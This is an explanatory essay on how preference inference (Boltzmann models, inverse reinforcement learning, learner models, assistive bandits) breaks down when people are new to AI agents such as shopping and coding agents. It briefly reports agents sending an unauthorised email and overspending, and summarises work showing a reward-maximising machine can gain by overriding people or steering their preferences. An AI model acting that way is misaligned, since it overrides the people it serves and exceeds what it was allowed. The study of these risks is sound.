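# Inferring preferences in domains where no human has expertise yet

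## How preferences are inferred, and what inexperience breaks

Preference inference uses what people do and say to work out what they want. Economists study purchases, and AI researchers study recordings of people performing tasks. Nearly all of this work assumes that people understand the options they are choosing between, but a new technology can create options that nobody understands yet.

A person setting up an AI agent to do the household shopping has to choose how much freedom to give it. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, and PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes agents that can fill a grocery cart and pay for it. The autonomous setting lets the agent buy what it selects and send a receipt, while the approval setting requires the person's agreement before every payment. Someone who has never had a program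 spend their money before may pick the autonomous setting without understanding what they are agreeing to. The company that sells the agent would still like to interpret that choice as a wish for convenience and design the next version to match. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* was already advising readers on how to protect their finances from unwanted purchases by AI.

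### From a choice to a preference

A preference is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them, whether or not the person can state it. Observers can't see this ranking, so they infer it either from what people say they would choose (stated preference) or from what people actually choose (revealed preference).

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) collected stated preferences from 289 US adults who had used AI. Each respondent read descriptions of nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, such as personal finance, and rated how much of each task they would hand over if an AI could do all of it. Many leaned towards what the researchers call bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work and the person stays involved or makes the final decision. Respondents who had never done a task themselves answered hypothetically, and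 even those who had done it may never have handed it to an agent.

Usage records provide evidence of revealed preferences. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. New users also interrupted the agent less often, in about 5% of work steps compared with 9% for experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Someone who saw only the interruption figures might instead conclude that beginners trust the agent more.

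An observer can therefore infer someone's preferences from an action only with an account of how those preferences led to the action. AI researchers have formalised this inference as inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from the observed behaviour of a person, called the demonstrator, to the reward function that would explain it. A reward function represents the demonstrator's preferences by giving each outcome or action a number, higher for what the person wants more. The algorithm infers this function by inverting a model of behaviour (*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, 2024), and the researcher has to assume that model before the inference starts (Giles and Chan, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, 2020).

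The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, which *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the most popular model of random error in this field. It says that a person picks option *a* with a probability that grows with how much the option is worth to them:

P(a) ∝ exp(β·U(a))

U(a) is the number that the reward function gives to option *a*. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the probability of choosing an option is its exp(β·U) divided by the sum of exp(β·U) over all the options on offer. β sets how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. Only differences in U affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to the value of every option changes none of them. This is one reason nobody can recover the exact reward function from behaviour, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*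 (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled argument for the Boltzmann formula. It starts from a person who settles for good enough, so that on average their choices fall short of the best available by some fixed amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The one with the greatest entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions about the person, follows the Boltzmann formula, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. Researchers have used the same formula for direct comparisons between options, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts, so using survey answers instead of behaviour does not avoid its assumptions.

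The most important assumption here, called the competence assumption, is that a demonstrator understands the options and mostly picks what serves their ends. In the formula, U(a) is what option a is really worth to the person, who makes random errors but still chooses better options more often.

### The spending agent, worked through

Suppose the person with the shopping agent values either convenience or control, and the observer initially assigns each a 50% probability. The setting that serves what the person values is worth 1 to them, and the other is worth 0. Let β be 2.

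Someone who values convenience then picks the autonomous setting with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), which is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88%, while someone who values control picks it by mistake about 12% of the time. The first person is 7.39 times as likely to pick "autonomous", so seeing that choice once raises the observer's estimate that the person values convenience from 50% to 88%. If the person sees the same screen twice more, on a new phone and after an update, and picks "autonomous" both times, the odds become 7.39 × 7.39 × 7.39, or about 403 to 1, and the estimate rises to about 99.75%.

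Now suppose the person has mixed up the two settings and believes that "autonomous" is the one that asks first. Someone who wants control would then pick "autonomous" 88% of the time, so the same three choices imply a probability of about 0.25% that the person wants convenience.

An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance of a mix-up has to average over both possibilities. Someone who wants convenience is then exactly as likely to choose "autonomous" three times as someone who wants control, so the estimate stays at 50%, as it would after thirty such choices.

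| What the observer assumes | After 1 choice | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person understands the settings | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.75% |
| The person has swapped them | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| A swap is as likely as not | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A swap has a 10% chance | 80.5% | 88.6% | 89.8% |

(Each figure is the observer's probability that the person values convenience, when every choice so far was "autonomous" and any swap lasts throughout.)

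The bottom row is probably closer to ordinary life. If the chance of a mix-up is 10%, the estimate climbs towards 90% but never passes it, however many choices are observed. If the person instead understands the settings but chooses carelessly, with β at 0.5, three choices give only about 82%, but twelve give the same 99.75% as before. More data therefore corrects for random error, but not for a mistake the person makes in the same direction every time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) conclude more generally in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do even when the researcher already knows the reward, the researcher cannot recover the right reward from observed behaviour alone.

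People probably seldom misread two settings so completely, and an estimate of 90% may be good enough for most product decisions, but that depends on how the observer arrived at the other 10%. With a familiar product, the observer can estimate it from long-standing customers, who know what the settings do and can say what they wanted. A purchasing agent in its first year has no long-standing customers, so the observer has to guess how often people are confused, and that guess determines the answer.

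### What a newcomer may lack

The swapped settings represent one kind of inexperience, in which a newcomer doesn't know what the options do. Two other kinds would show up differently and need different remedies. A newcomer may understand the options but lack the skill to get what they want, or they may not yet have formed a preference.

Missing knowledge is easy to find among the first users of agents. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts by users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer. One user discovered that they had been paying a commercial model's rates for the agent to check the schedule automatically 48 times a day. People with complaints of this sort objected to spending they hadn't noticed, and rarely to a high price. Of the posts about what the agent consumed and billed for,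 35.3% described the user's concern as satisfied, the lowest share for any of 18 aspects of the agent, compared with 54.6% of all posts. A language model coded the posts, and annoyed users may write more of them, so the percentages describe this set of posts rather than agent users at large. But an observer who took those users' settings before the bill arrived as proof that they accepted the cost would have been wrong about at least some of them.

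The cautious setting can mislead a beginner too. A person who picks it presumably expects to check each purchase. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's programming agent accept 93% of approval prompts, and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who chose the approval setting to keep control may end up with much less of it than the label implies.

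*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) explains why people are often slow to learn which choices serve their interests. It distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and lists limited personal experience among five conditions that make the two differ. People learn mainly from feedback on their own actions. Customers learn to return videos on time by paying a late fee, but a middle-aged worker gets no comparable lesson on whether she is saving enough for retirement. Watching others is a poor substitute. After employees of Enron and WorldCom lost retirement savings held largely in their employer's shares, workers at other US firms did little to reduce their own holdings of company stock. Someone whose agent overspends by a few dollars a week on groceries may get no clearer feedback than someone saving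 for a pension.

With a gap in skill, by contrast, the person understands the options and knows what they want. One OpenClaw user in the study by Ma and colleagues had set an alert at 40,000 input tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) and had arranged for the agent to cut back at that point, but the agent used more than 100,000 per message. Someone inferring this user's preferences from the bill alone would wrongly conclude that they didn't care about cost.

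Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how large such gaps are. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a classifier rated how well each user knew the subject of the task. Novices' sessions reached verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at the intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without a line of code written in 19% of cases, against 5–7% for everyone else. Many of those novices may not have known how to steer the agent, but treating their quitting as a revealed preference would lead us to conclude that they cared less about the result. The comparison holds the kind of work, its value and the month constant, but the ratings come from the same transcripts as the outcomes, so a session that went badly could have made its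 user look like a novice. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, which suggests that this gap may close fairly early.

The hardest case is the person who has no view yet. Someone who has never delegated their food shopping may not know whether they would miss choosing the food. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, hints at this problem. Nearly all of the students regretted delegating after the agent sent an email they had not authorised, but students also regretted delegating when the agent had made no error. Perhaps they had always cared about doing the task themselves and misjudged how it would feel to hand it over, or perhaps they began to care only once they had handed it over. In the second case, theirs would be a constructed preference, which forms while a person is answering or choosing and so depends on how the question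 is asked.

The observer has a worse problem when the person has formed no view than when they have mixed up the settings. Someone who mixed up the settings still has a true U, which a better model could recover, but someone who has formed no view may have no U at all, and the formula will return a number anyway. If the person left the agent on "autonomous" three times because that was the default, the arithmetic above still gives 99.75% for convenience. Defaults can have very large effects. At four companies that Beshears and colleagues discuss, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the retirement savings plan six months after hire when they had to sign up themselves, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Some of the difference is due to procrastination and to the belief that the default was a recommendation, neither of which shows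 what the employees wanted.

Each method for unfamiliar domains suits some of these gaps better than others. A deliberative poll aims to fill gaps in knowledge by informing people. A representative sample answers the same questions before and after a balanced briefing and discussion (AI glasses that record on their own have been one subject). Informing people is also part of the aim of a technology assessment, an organised study of a technology's likely effects. Models of learning demonstrators treat a person's early choices as attempts, which allows for missing skill and for facts that people pick up as they go. Letting people use the technology and then asking them again can help with all three gaps, though it changes people as well as teaching them. When people have no view, the remaining options are to reason from values they already hold in other areas or to decide in a way that leaves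 them room to make up their minds.

### Why experts cannot answer for everyone else

People who lack experience usually ask someone who has it. A worker who cannot make sense of a pension plan can go to an adviser who knows the products and has seen enough clients retire to know what people tend to regret at seventy. With a shopping agent, only the first kind of knowledge is available. An engineer who built the agent can say exactly when it will pay without asking, but knows no more than the customer about what it is like to have an agent choose one's groceries for ten years, because nobody has done that. Even a full account of how the agent works would not settle what other people should want from it.

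*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) compares how workers and AI experts rated 844 work tasks. The 1,500 US workers, from 104 occupations, rated tasks from their own jobs, and 52 experts rated the same tasks. One scale ran from 1, where the agent handles the task alone, to 5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Workers and experts gave matching ratings on 26.9% of the tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5%, and less on the remaining quarter.

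The survey's wording makes it hard to read the 47.5% as a conflict between what people want and what machines can do. Shao and colleagues treat the workers' ratings as the level of involvement they desire, but the survey asked how much collaboration they would *need* to complete the task effectively. A worker who underrated the agent would answer "a lot" without particularly wishing to be involved, and Shao and colleagues grant that workers may not fully know what current systems can do. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from gaps in the workers' knowledge, which the experts could correct. Another question allows a cleaner comparison because it asked workers directly how much they would want an AI to do the task for them. Their answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with the experts' ratings of what AI could do, so knowing which tasks an agent can perform barely helped predict which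 ones people wanted to give up. The experts also disagreed among themselves, scoring a little over 0.5 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports a similar split between academic AI experts and members of the public who judged the same projections about AI. The experts' ratings of risk and benefit varied widely across projections, and they considered a large share of the projections useful. The public's ratings varied less, and they saw most projections as risky. The experts may see distinctions that others miss, but they also chose careers in AI, so they are hardly neutral about whether it is worth having. The ratings can't distinguish between these two explanations.

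Experts can still help. In the worked example, a single reliable statement from an engineer, that the autonomous setting does not ask before it pays, would be more useful than any number of further choices if the person heard it before choosing. But the engineer cannot supply the person's ranking of convenience against control.

Early adopters, who take up a technology before most others, seem like better stand-ins because they have used it for a while. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. Using AI may have increased their desire for automation, or people who already wanted automation may have been the first to try it. There is good reason to suspect the second explanation. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder. When Shao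 and colleagues compared their survey with usage records for the chatbot Claude from around the start of 2025, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of its use.

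## Inferring preferences from people who are still learning

Since neither experts nor early adopters can represent everyone else, an observer often has only beginners' choices as evidence. To interpret those choices, AI researchers make assumptions about the beginner, such as how skilled they are or how they learn from results. Some assumption is necessary because any behaviour fits any preferences if the person is bad enough at pursuing them.

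### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is then p(R), and the observer has to infer R from it.

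Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data couldn't help. The observer still can't rule out any reward function R, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed behaviour, and together they explain everything the person does. The example of the customer who confused a shopping agent's settings is a mild case of this problem.

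Preferring simple explanations does not rule out contrived ones, such as a planner that ignores what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that three contrived explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

| Planner | Reward function | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|
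| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for the rest | Wants exactly what they do and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for the rest | Always does what they like least |

The three contrived explanations are simple because they contain little more than the information needed to reproduce the behaviour, which any explanation must contain. A realistic explanation would also have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived explanations are simple in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They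 argue informally that realistic explanations are more complex, and call this a conjecture.

We can also reverse the sign of every reward in a realistic explanation and have the planner reverse it back. The predicted behaviour stays the same and the program grows by perhaps a line, but in the new explanation the person wants the opposite. An observer who favours simple explanations therefore can't even tell whether someone likes or dislikes what they are getting. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

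Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may have called to win the money, believing the odds favored her, or to flatter Bob by letting him win, believing his confidence meant he had the tens. An observer could tell which by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she pursues what she wants once she knows how to get it.

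The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physics, where this kind of ambiguity is harmless because a physicist can use either of two theories that make all the same predictions. An assistant that acts on Alice's preferences can't treat two explanations of her behavior as interchangeable, because it would do opposite things depending on whether she wants money or wants Bob to win.

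People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Every method for learning from beginners includes some, and when the technology is new, their source is open to question.

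### Estimating skill and preferences together

One such assumption is that beginners make the same kind of mistakes as experts, only more of them. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, define expertise as the ability to choose actions that fit one's own aims, and represent a lack of it as random noise. An observer can then consider many combinations of preferences and noise level, and ask how well each combination predicts what the person did. (The noise parameter in their formulas is also called β, but there a high β means low expertise, the reverse of the β in the Boltzmann formula used here.)

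Most of the tests used simulated people, who steered a robot across maps with preferred roads, busy areas, slow areas and areas to avoid. Each had their own view of how much these rules mattered compared with a short route, and had high, medium or low expertise. Across 300 runs, the observer watched 20 trips and estimated preferences and expertise together. For comparison, a second observer assumed a wrong level of expertise and estimated only the preferences, and a third assumed wrong preferences and estimated only the expertise.

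Assuming the wrong level of expertise made the error about 100 times as large, measured by how much the estimated preferences would change the value of the person's situation. That figure probably overstates the usual effect, because Carreno-Medrano and colleagues deliberately chose the wrong level from a different expertise group. The joint method usually placed a person in the right group within five trips but needed about fifteen to estimate their preferences well. The error was about six times as large when the observer's list of candidates didn't include the true combination.

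The same study applied the method to six real people, who had marked roads and restricted areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse and then driven a robot through it once. One of them took 176 steps and went against their own road directions 40 times. The method inferred that this person cared about the roads but was unskilled. A skilled driver with the inferred preferences would have needed 110 steps, all on the roads and none in the wrong direction. This sounds like what the person meant. But nobody knew their true preferences, so Carreno-Medrano and colleagues could only check whether the answer was plausible.

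The ambiguity returned with another of the six drivers, whose trip was nearly as good as that of a user the method rated as more expert. The observer couldn't tell whether this driver was skilled and didn't care about using the roads, or unskilled and didn't care about avoiding restricted areas. The assumption about noise wasn't enough to resolve this from a single trip, though more trips might have helped to do so.

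If a customer consistently makes the same mistake, such as swapping two settings, the method would infer that they are an expert who wants the opposite, because the mistake doesn't look like noise. The method also treats expertise as fixed, so it assumes someone has the same skill on their first trip and their twentieth.

### What a learner's change of mind reveals

A beginner's second choice may depend on how the first one turned out. Giles and Chan use this dependence as evidence. Their observer can see what the person does and what happens next, but can't see how much the person likes it. The procedure has four steps:

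1. The learner starts with an estimate of what each action is worth, which is zero for all of them, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with these estimates in place of the true values.
2. The learner sees the result and moves the estimate for that action towards the reward they received.
3. The observer keeps a simulated copy of the learner for each candidate reward function. In each copy, the observer fills in the reward that the person would have received if that candidate were true, and updates the estimates accordingly.
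4. When the person chooses again, the observer checks how probable each copy made that choice, and raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it well.

Their simplest case has two actions and two fruits. Action A usually gives an apple and action B usually gives a banana, but the fruits are switched with probability ε. The person prefers either apples or bananas, and the observer initially gives each a 50% chance. Let the preferred fruit be worth +1 and the other −1, let β be 2, and suppose that the first result sets the learner's estimate to the reward received.

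In the first round both estimates are zero, so the learner picks at random and the observer learns nothing. Suppose they picked A and got an apple. If they like apples, A is now worth +1 to them and the untried B is still worth 0. With the same β and the same gap in value as between the shopping agent's settings, they repeat A about 88% of the time. If they prefer bananas, A is worth −1 to them and they repeat it only 12% of the time. Seeing A again therefore raises the observer's probability that they like apples from 50% to 88%. (If the first result moved the estimate only halfway, the learner would repeat A after a liked fruit 73% of the time.)

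Unlike this person, a fixed demonstrator knows the odds from the start. For a demonstrator who likes apples, action A is worth 1 − 2ε on average and action B is worth 2ε − 1. As ε grows, these values get closer and an observer can infer less from the choice between them.

| Chance of getting the other fruit (ε) | Fixed demonstrator picks the better action | Learner repeats an action after a liked fruit |
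|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 88% |
| 25% | 88% | 88% |
| 40% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |

At 50% the actions have no influence on the fruit. A fixed demonstrator has no reason to prefer either action, so an observer would learn nothing from their choices. The learner still reacts to the fruit they happened to get, and this reaction shows which fruit they like. Over two rounds a fixed demonstrator makes two informative choices and the learner only one, so with these numbers the learner becomes more informative only once ε passes about 32%.

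This could matter for the shopping agent. If two settings lead to much the same groceries, we can infer little from a customer's choice between them, but a change of setting right after a bad delivery is evidence about that delivery.

Giles and Chan found similar effects in larger simulations. In one environment, four different reward functions would make a fixed demonstrator behave identically. With β at 5, 500 attempts by a learner were enough to identify the right one almost with certainty, while a fixed demonstrator gave no information about which it was. In randomly generated environments, a typical single attempt by a learner was less informative than one by a fixed demonstrator, but the learner's whole series of attempts was more informative. A fixed demonstrator repeatedly shows what the best behaviour is, whereas a learner reacts to a range of good and bad experiences.

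However, the observer has to know that the person is learning. Giles and Chan tested this on a five-by-five grid with one hole and two rewarding squares. Each rewarding square could be worth any whole number from 0 to 4, which makes 25 candidate reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, an observer who treated the learner as fixed gave the true candidate a probability barely above 4%. Treating a fixed demonstrator as a learner was about as bad.

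An observer who knew that the person was learning could be fairly wrong about how they learned and still infer something about their preferences. Giles and Chan varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how much a learner relies on the rewards that followed an action versus their own estimates of what comes next. When the true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the right reward function a probability of at least 20%.

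Treating a learner as fixed caused the largest errors in the earliest attempts, which supports researchers' common habit of letting people practise before recording them. But practice only helps if people can become competent within the session, and nobody can practise living with a purchasing agent for several years before observation begins. These learners were also all simulated, with known learning rules. Real customers' estimates don't start at zero, because they have hunches, advice from friends and experience of other products.

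### What an observer can be sure of

Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for mathematical guarantees that hold for every learner of a certain kind, which simulations can't provide. In their model, the learner sees the true reward after every step, while an observer sees only the learner's actions and has to keep predicting the reward function.

They first consider a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward that the learner has missed by not taking the single best action every time:

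Regret(T) = max over a of [R(a) + … + R(a)] − [R(a₁) + … + R(a_T)]

Both sums run over T rounds, and a₁ to a_T are the actions the learner took. A no-regret learner's total regret may keep growing, but it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. If total regret is at most √T, for example, the average is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. When the available actions depend on the situation, regret compares the learner with the best overall plan instead of the best single action.

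The second kind is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses by the Boltzmann formula using estimates that approach the true values over time. This person still makes mistakes after learning, but fewer when more is at stake.

| What the observer wants to predict | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Open (conjectured) |
| How often a Boltzmann chooser with these preferences would take each action | Impossible in general | Open (conjectured) |
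| The value of every action | Impossible in general | Guaranteed |

(A guarantee means that the observer's total error stays within a proven bound that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, provided the learner learns fast enough. For the values, it holds with high probability and once the learner has tried every option.)

The guarantee for the best action needs only a simple method, in which the observer predicts that the learner's last action is best. If the learner rarely chooses badly, this prediction is usually right. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1.

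The impossibility results come from an equally simple case, in which a learner takes the same action in every round. That action may be worth 1 and the others nothing, or all the actions may be worth the same. The learner has no regret and behaves identically in both cases, so any prediction the observer makes will be wrong by a fixed amount, in every round, for at least one of them. Similarly, someone who settles on the approval setting and never changes it may care about control a great deal or hardly at all. A company can't infer from this behavior whether the customer would give up the setting for a discount of five dollars a month.

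An observer can infer from a Boltzmann learner's mistakes how much more the learner values one setting than another. If β is 2 and the learner ends up choosing one setting 88% of the time and the other 12%, the first is worth 1 more to them. If the split is 98% to 2%, it is worth about 1.95 more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn observed frequencies into values this way, and show that the total error comes from the observer's error about what the learner currently believes and the learner's own error about what is true. The observer has to know β, because the same frequencies would imply differences twice as large if β were 1 instead of 2.

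In the simplest setting, where the situation never changes, the proven bound already implies some guarantee for the open entries in the table, because an observer who has nearly the right values can't be far wrong about the best action. But the proven bound becomes very weak when the learner hardly ever takes one of the actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a bound without that weakness.

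Real people probably don't resemble the Boltzmann learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect one would need to know every value exactly, and people don't. A person who is learning well should also make fewer mistakes over time, and so come to resemble the no-regret learner. An observer who wants to know how strong that person's preferences are would learn more by watching them earlier.

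### Helping while the person finds out

So far the observer has only watched, but a recommendation system or a shopping agent also acts, and can influence what the person gets to try. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this situation with a standard model of learning by trial and error. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, whose average payoffs the player doesn't know at first. In the assistive version, the person asks the machine for an option, the machine decides which one to carry out, and only the person observes the payoff.

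If the person already knows what they like and only makes random slips, the machine can carry out their most frequent request and will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the process lasts. Chan and colleagues prove that the same approach can fail permanently when the person is still learning.

Suppose that a shopping agent suits a customer on 80% of occasions, worth +1, and goes wrong on the other 20%, worth −1. Shopping by hand is always worth 0, so the agent is better by 0.6 on average. Each customer uses the agent until its average so far falls below zero, then goes back to shopping by hand. A quarter of customers eventually leave, including the fifth who leave after the first delivery. They get no more deliveries from the agent, so they never discover that they were unlucky. A machine that follows their most frequent request will soon stop offering them the agent, and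 an observer would record that a quarter of customers don't want it.

Unlike random slips, which cancel out over time, these early mistakes are self-perpetuating. The remedy is to make sure the person occasionally tries every option again. Chan and colleagues prove that if a learner most often asks for the option with the best average so far, a machine that schedules such trials less and less often can lead the pair to the best option in the long run. When they trained a machine that could either act itself or let the person choose, it learned a similar pattern. It first tried the options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally stuck with the apparent favourite.

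They also found that the best learners aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who stays with an option after a good result and switches after a bad one does poorly alone, because they abandon good options after one bad result. But the machine can infer from each request exactly how the last round went. With rewards of either 0 or 1, a machine can use this to do as well as the best possible learner. In a simulation with four options and 50 rounds, such a pair scored 3.5 points less than they would have by always choosing the best option, while the best unassisted learner scored 3.2 points less.

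The machine's assumptions about the person matter a lot. Chan and colleagues compared machines trained for the way the person actually learns with machines that treated the person as an informed expert who sometimes makes mistakes.

| How the simulated person learns | Machine knows this | Machine assumes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
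| Stays after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

(Each figure is the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no assistance.)

In four of the five cases, help based on the wrong assumption was worse than no help. It was also not enough to know that the person was learning, since the person in the first row lost about 2.2 points when the machine had been trained for the learner in the third or fourth row. This is less encouraging than Giles and Chan's gridworld result, where a roughly correct model of learning was usually good enough. An observer with a slightly wrong model may still rank the candidates correctly, but a machine that acts on a wrong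 model also changes what the person experiences next.

One policy, trained for the person in the first row, did help all four less-than-optimal learners. A designer who knows nothing about how customers learn might start with it, though these learners were again simulated. Chan and colleagues call for research into how real people learn. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), gives the machine direct information about how variable each option's results are. This could help when people avoid an option because it is unpredictable, which an observer might otherwise mistake for dislike of what it usually gives.

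A machine that helps people explore also has power over them. Armstrong and Mindermann show in a simple model that when a person isn't fully rational, a machine that maximises their inferred reward gains by overriding their behaviour. It may even gain by pushing them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Trying an unfamiliar brand of coffee on someone's behalf is presumably harmless, but spending their savings to learn their preferences could harm them. The bandit model doesn't distinguish between these cases unless its designer builds the difference into the rewards.

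### Combining people who each know a little

Even if no single beginner is competent overall, several may be competent at different things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. Instead, the researcher sets a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour may fall short of the best possible. Each limit rules out every reward function under which that demonstrator's behaviour would exceed it. Kim and colleagues call the reward functions that satisfy every limit the feasible reward set.

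Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set of reward functions, and shrinks it if the new demonstrator explores enough that the others did not and the declared limit is tight enough. Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can come close to the set of reward functions under which the best behaviour is optimal, even if every demonstrator is far from optimal, as long as their combined experience covers enough.

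They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut and walked past the other 19. With one demonstrator, the best route fell short by 0.389 on average when judged by the inferred reward function. With all 20, the shortfall was 0.043. A standard method based on the Boltzmann model improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of the demonstrators were taking the long way round.

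In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the other four. Kim and colleagues trained a language model on this data to judge answers, then measured how often it preferred a correct answer to one with at most one mistake. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

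For a new technology, it is hard to know what limits to declare. Limits that are too strict exclude the person's true preferences, and limits that are too loose exclude almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results, but checking requires some independent sign of what a good result is. The feasible set also always contains the reward function that values everything equally, under which nobody can make a mistake. To avoid picking it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from some behaviour already known to be worse.

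The method also depends on people having different gaps in their knowledge. If every early customer overlooks the same charge, studying more of them won't reveal that they would have objected to it. The method assumes that all demonstrators want the same thing, which is reasonable for people solving arithmetic problems but much less so for people deciding how far to trust a machine with their money.

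### What new domains do to these assumptions

All of these methods assume a fixed true reward function, which is doubtful for someone with no experience of the options. The models of learners also assume that people see the results of their choices promptly, get to try again, and eventually learn what serves them. Some uses of AI fit these assumptions fairly well, but many of the decisions that matter more do not. For example, a customer whose agent substitutes one brand of pasta for another finds out at dinner how good it is, and may face the same choice next week.

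Delayed results can mislead an observer even when nobody has misunderstood anything. Suppose a customer cares only about the agent's effect on their yearly budget, which won't be visible for months. Until then they have learned nothing, and in the model they choose between two settings at random. One customer in eight will repeat their first setting three times in a row by chance. An observer who assumes the customer felt the effect at once would apply the apple-and-banana calculation to each repeat and become 99.75% sure that this customer likes the results.

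The problem is worse when the early results are good and the later ones bad. AI glasses that record on their own may be useful to the wearer from the first day, but a recording may embarrass a friend three years later. The wearer quickly learns that they like the glasses, and the observer learns this too. The guarantees of Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't help here, because they assume that the learner sees the full reward after every step. The friend may also never have made a choice that anyone could observe.

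Learner models can infer almost nothing from one-off decisions. In the fruit example, all of the evidence came from the second choice. A no-regret guarantee is also uninformative at the start. If regret after T choices is at most √T and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average loss can be as high as 1 after one choice, which is the whole distance between the best outcome and the worst, and 0.5 after four. A mathematics department that reorganises its hiring around machine-written proofs can't do so a hundred times and compare the results. Pooling data from many departments, as with Kim and colleagues' demonstrators, would help only if they wanted the same thing and made different mistakes.

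People may also stop before they have learned enough, like the customers who gave up after a bad delivery. Giles and Chan note that their simulated learners aren't guaranteed to reach good behaviour if they explore too little. Even people who persist may be learning about something that keeps changing. If a company replaces its agent with a more capable one every few months, a customer's experience of the old version is only partly relevant to the new one. If the customer becomes more cautious after an update, an observer can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the customer has learned something about themselves or has started learning again.

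## Whether a preference exists before people have experience

Researchers who model people as learners assume that a beginner already has preferences. Psychologists and economists have argued since the 1970s about how often that is true, mostly by asking people about wine, bets and unpleasant noises.

### Two accounts of where answers come from

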